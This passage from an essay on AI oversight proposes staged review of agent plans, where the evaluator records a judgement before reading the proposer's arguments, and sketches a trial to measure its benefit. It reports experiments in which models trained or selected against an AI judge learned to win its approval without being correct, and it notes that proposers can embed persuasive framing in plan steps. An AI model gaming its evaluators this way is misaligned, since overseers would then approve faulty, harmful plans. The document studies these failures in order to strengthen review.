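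Selective staging would also help people stay alert. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and secretly replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If people had to fill in a form for every plan, they might start doing that automatically too.

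With AI evaluators, the extra review is almost free. At the conference paper experiment's price of about 6 cents a review, three extra reviews for each of 1,000 plans would cost less than $200. Delays may also be less disruptive. When OpenAI's reviewer denied 7 actions, the agent found a safer alternative to 4 of them on its own. If delays averaged five minutes, the 20 extra ones would total less than two hours. Staging would then be worthwhile even for preventing fairly minor harms, provided it caught any extra harmful plans at all.

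### Where the analogy fails

A forensic examiner can describe the ridges in a smudged fingerprint without knowing anything about the crime, but an evaluator can't judge whether it is right to delete a database without knowing what its owner wants. The actions-only version of Anthropic's check had this problem, although it also missed the fewest dangerous actions. The evaluator in the migration example therefore received the shop's request along with the steps, even though this departs from the strict forensic order.

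Some faults don't depend on the purpose, however. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and asked AI models to find them with and without the original request. Withholding the request changed a combined score for errors found and false alarms by +3.0, +2.2 and −0.2 percentage points for the three models. Song did not test whether these small differences were due to chance, but they suggest that a reviewer can find many internal mistakes without knowing what the work is for. That reviewer still couldn't tell that an otherwise correct plan moves the wrong database.

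A proposer can also write its reasons into the steps. "Delete the old database, which is now redundant" contains an argument, and so does a script named "safe_cleanup". Anthropic's check removes the agent's descriptions of its actions and leaves only the commands. If a command runs a script the agent wrote earlier, the check evaluates the script's contents. A case manager could do the same for plans but would have to keep real conditions, because removing the condition from "Delete the old database if the restore test succeeds" changes the step.

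Even careful editing would leave some persuasive content in a plan. A step labelled "check" makes a plan look careful, but the check in the migration example could never have found the missing orders.

Unlike fingerprints, AI proposers can adapt to the people who examine them. Zhou trained small language models by rewarding them for answers that an AI judge accepted. Although nobody had told the models to deceive the judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

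Gozel got a similar result without any training. A model wrote eight short programs at a time, and each new batch started from the two that scored best on visible tests and an AI judge's rating. On a task that involved merging time intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. In one case the judge described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

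The same pressure can shape the steps of a plan, so hiding the arguments doesn't solve this. If a company keeps whichever proposer gets the most plans past the first record, it will end up with steps that look good at that stage. It should keep the results of staged review out of the proposer's training and choose between proposers by how their plans turned out.

The proposer and evaluator may also make the same mistakes. Forensic examiners who trained together have this problem to some extent, but two copies of one model have identical training. Zhou found that even when three models from different developers all had to agree, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the trained model produced. It works better to have the judge commit to its own answer first, because it then accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can wrongly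 accept at most 7% of the wrong answers.

This limit doesn't help when the judge is bad at the task. When Gozel's judge had to commit to its own solution first, the number of faulty programs with high scores on the interval task fell to zero in both runs. On another task, reading durations such as "1h30m" from text, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 because the judge's solution was wrong. In one of these runs, the final programs did exactly as well on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

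An operator can test for this weakness beforehand. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times, which cost about 15 pence for the larger judge. Neither judge ever solved the duration task. The smaller judge solved the interval task every time and the larger one only once, so the larger judge's perfect record in judging that task may have involved some luck. Before relying on an evaluator for migrations, a company could give it several old migration plans with known faults and count how many of the faults it finds.

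Using a different model as the second evaluator may also help. In Song's experiment, the model that had written the material reviewed it in a fresh conversation. Two such reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review and one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the other developer's best model, so that model may simply have been a better reviewer.

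### A trial of benefit and cost

A trial of the procedure needs plans with known faults. Extra review can catch more faults even if the order of disclosure has no effect, so the trial should include a comparison condition in which reviewers put the same extra effort into a second ordinary review.

| Condition | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary review | The evaluator receives the steps, facts and arguments together |
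| Blind review | The evaluator receives the steps and facts but never the arguments |
| Advisory rule | The evaluator makes a first record, reads the rest and decides freely |
| Reversal rule | The same, but a second evaluator checks any confident objection that the first one drops |
| Two ordinary reviews | Two evaluators receive everything, and a person settles disagreements |

Researchers can apply the split rule without a separate condition by pairing each blind review with an ordinary review of the same plan and sending the disagreements to a person.

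Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, offer a useful model for the materials. They paired each sound plan with a twin containing one planted fault, then scored evaluators by subtracting the share of sound plans rejected from the share of faulty plans caught. An evaluator that rejects everything scores zero. In the migration example, the sound plan would pause orders during the copy, while its faulty twin would keep taking them.

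Every plan would need a rationale, and the rationales for sound and faulty plans should look alike. For example, a sound plan might contain a step that appears dangerous until a true fact explains it, while the matching faulty plan would come with a false explanation stated just as confidently. The researchers should run every plan on a copy of a real system, because a planted fault may be harmless and a supposedly sound plan may fail.

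If ordinary review catches 70% of faulty plans and staged review catches 80%, about 300 pairs of plans in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. AI evaluators could review all 600 plans in one condition for about $35 per round. Human evaluators, at 13 minutes a plan, would need 130 hours for each staged condition. Detecting an improvement of only 5 percentage points would take about 1,250 pairs, which would still be cheap with AI evaluators but very expensive with people.

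The researchers should score the first record and the final judgement separately. They should also count the useful corrections that the reversal rule blocks, and record how long each review and delay lasts. Human evaluators should work through realistic queues, since Anthropic's testers became much less alert over long sessions.

Catching a harmful plan and delaying a sound one don't matter equally, so the final score should weight them by how much each kind of error hurts the company concerned. If 2% of plans are harmful, each harmful plan causes 80 hours of damage and each delay loses two hours, then a one-percentage-point rise in false rejections cancels the benefit of catching about 1.2 percentage points more of the harmful plans. The company should then subtract the extra review time from any remaining benefit. If staging beats one ordinary review but not two, the company should add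 a second ordinary review instead of staging.
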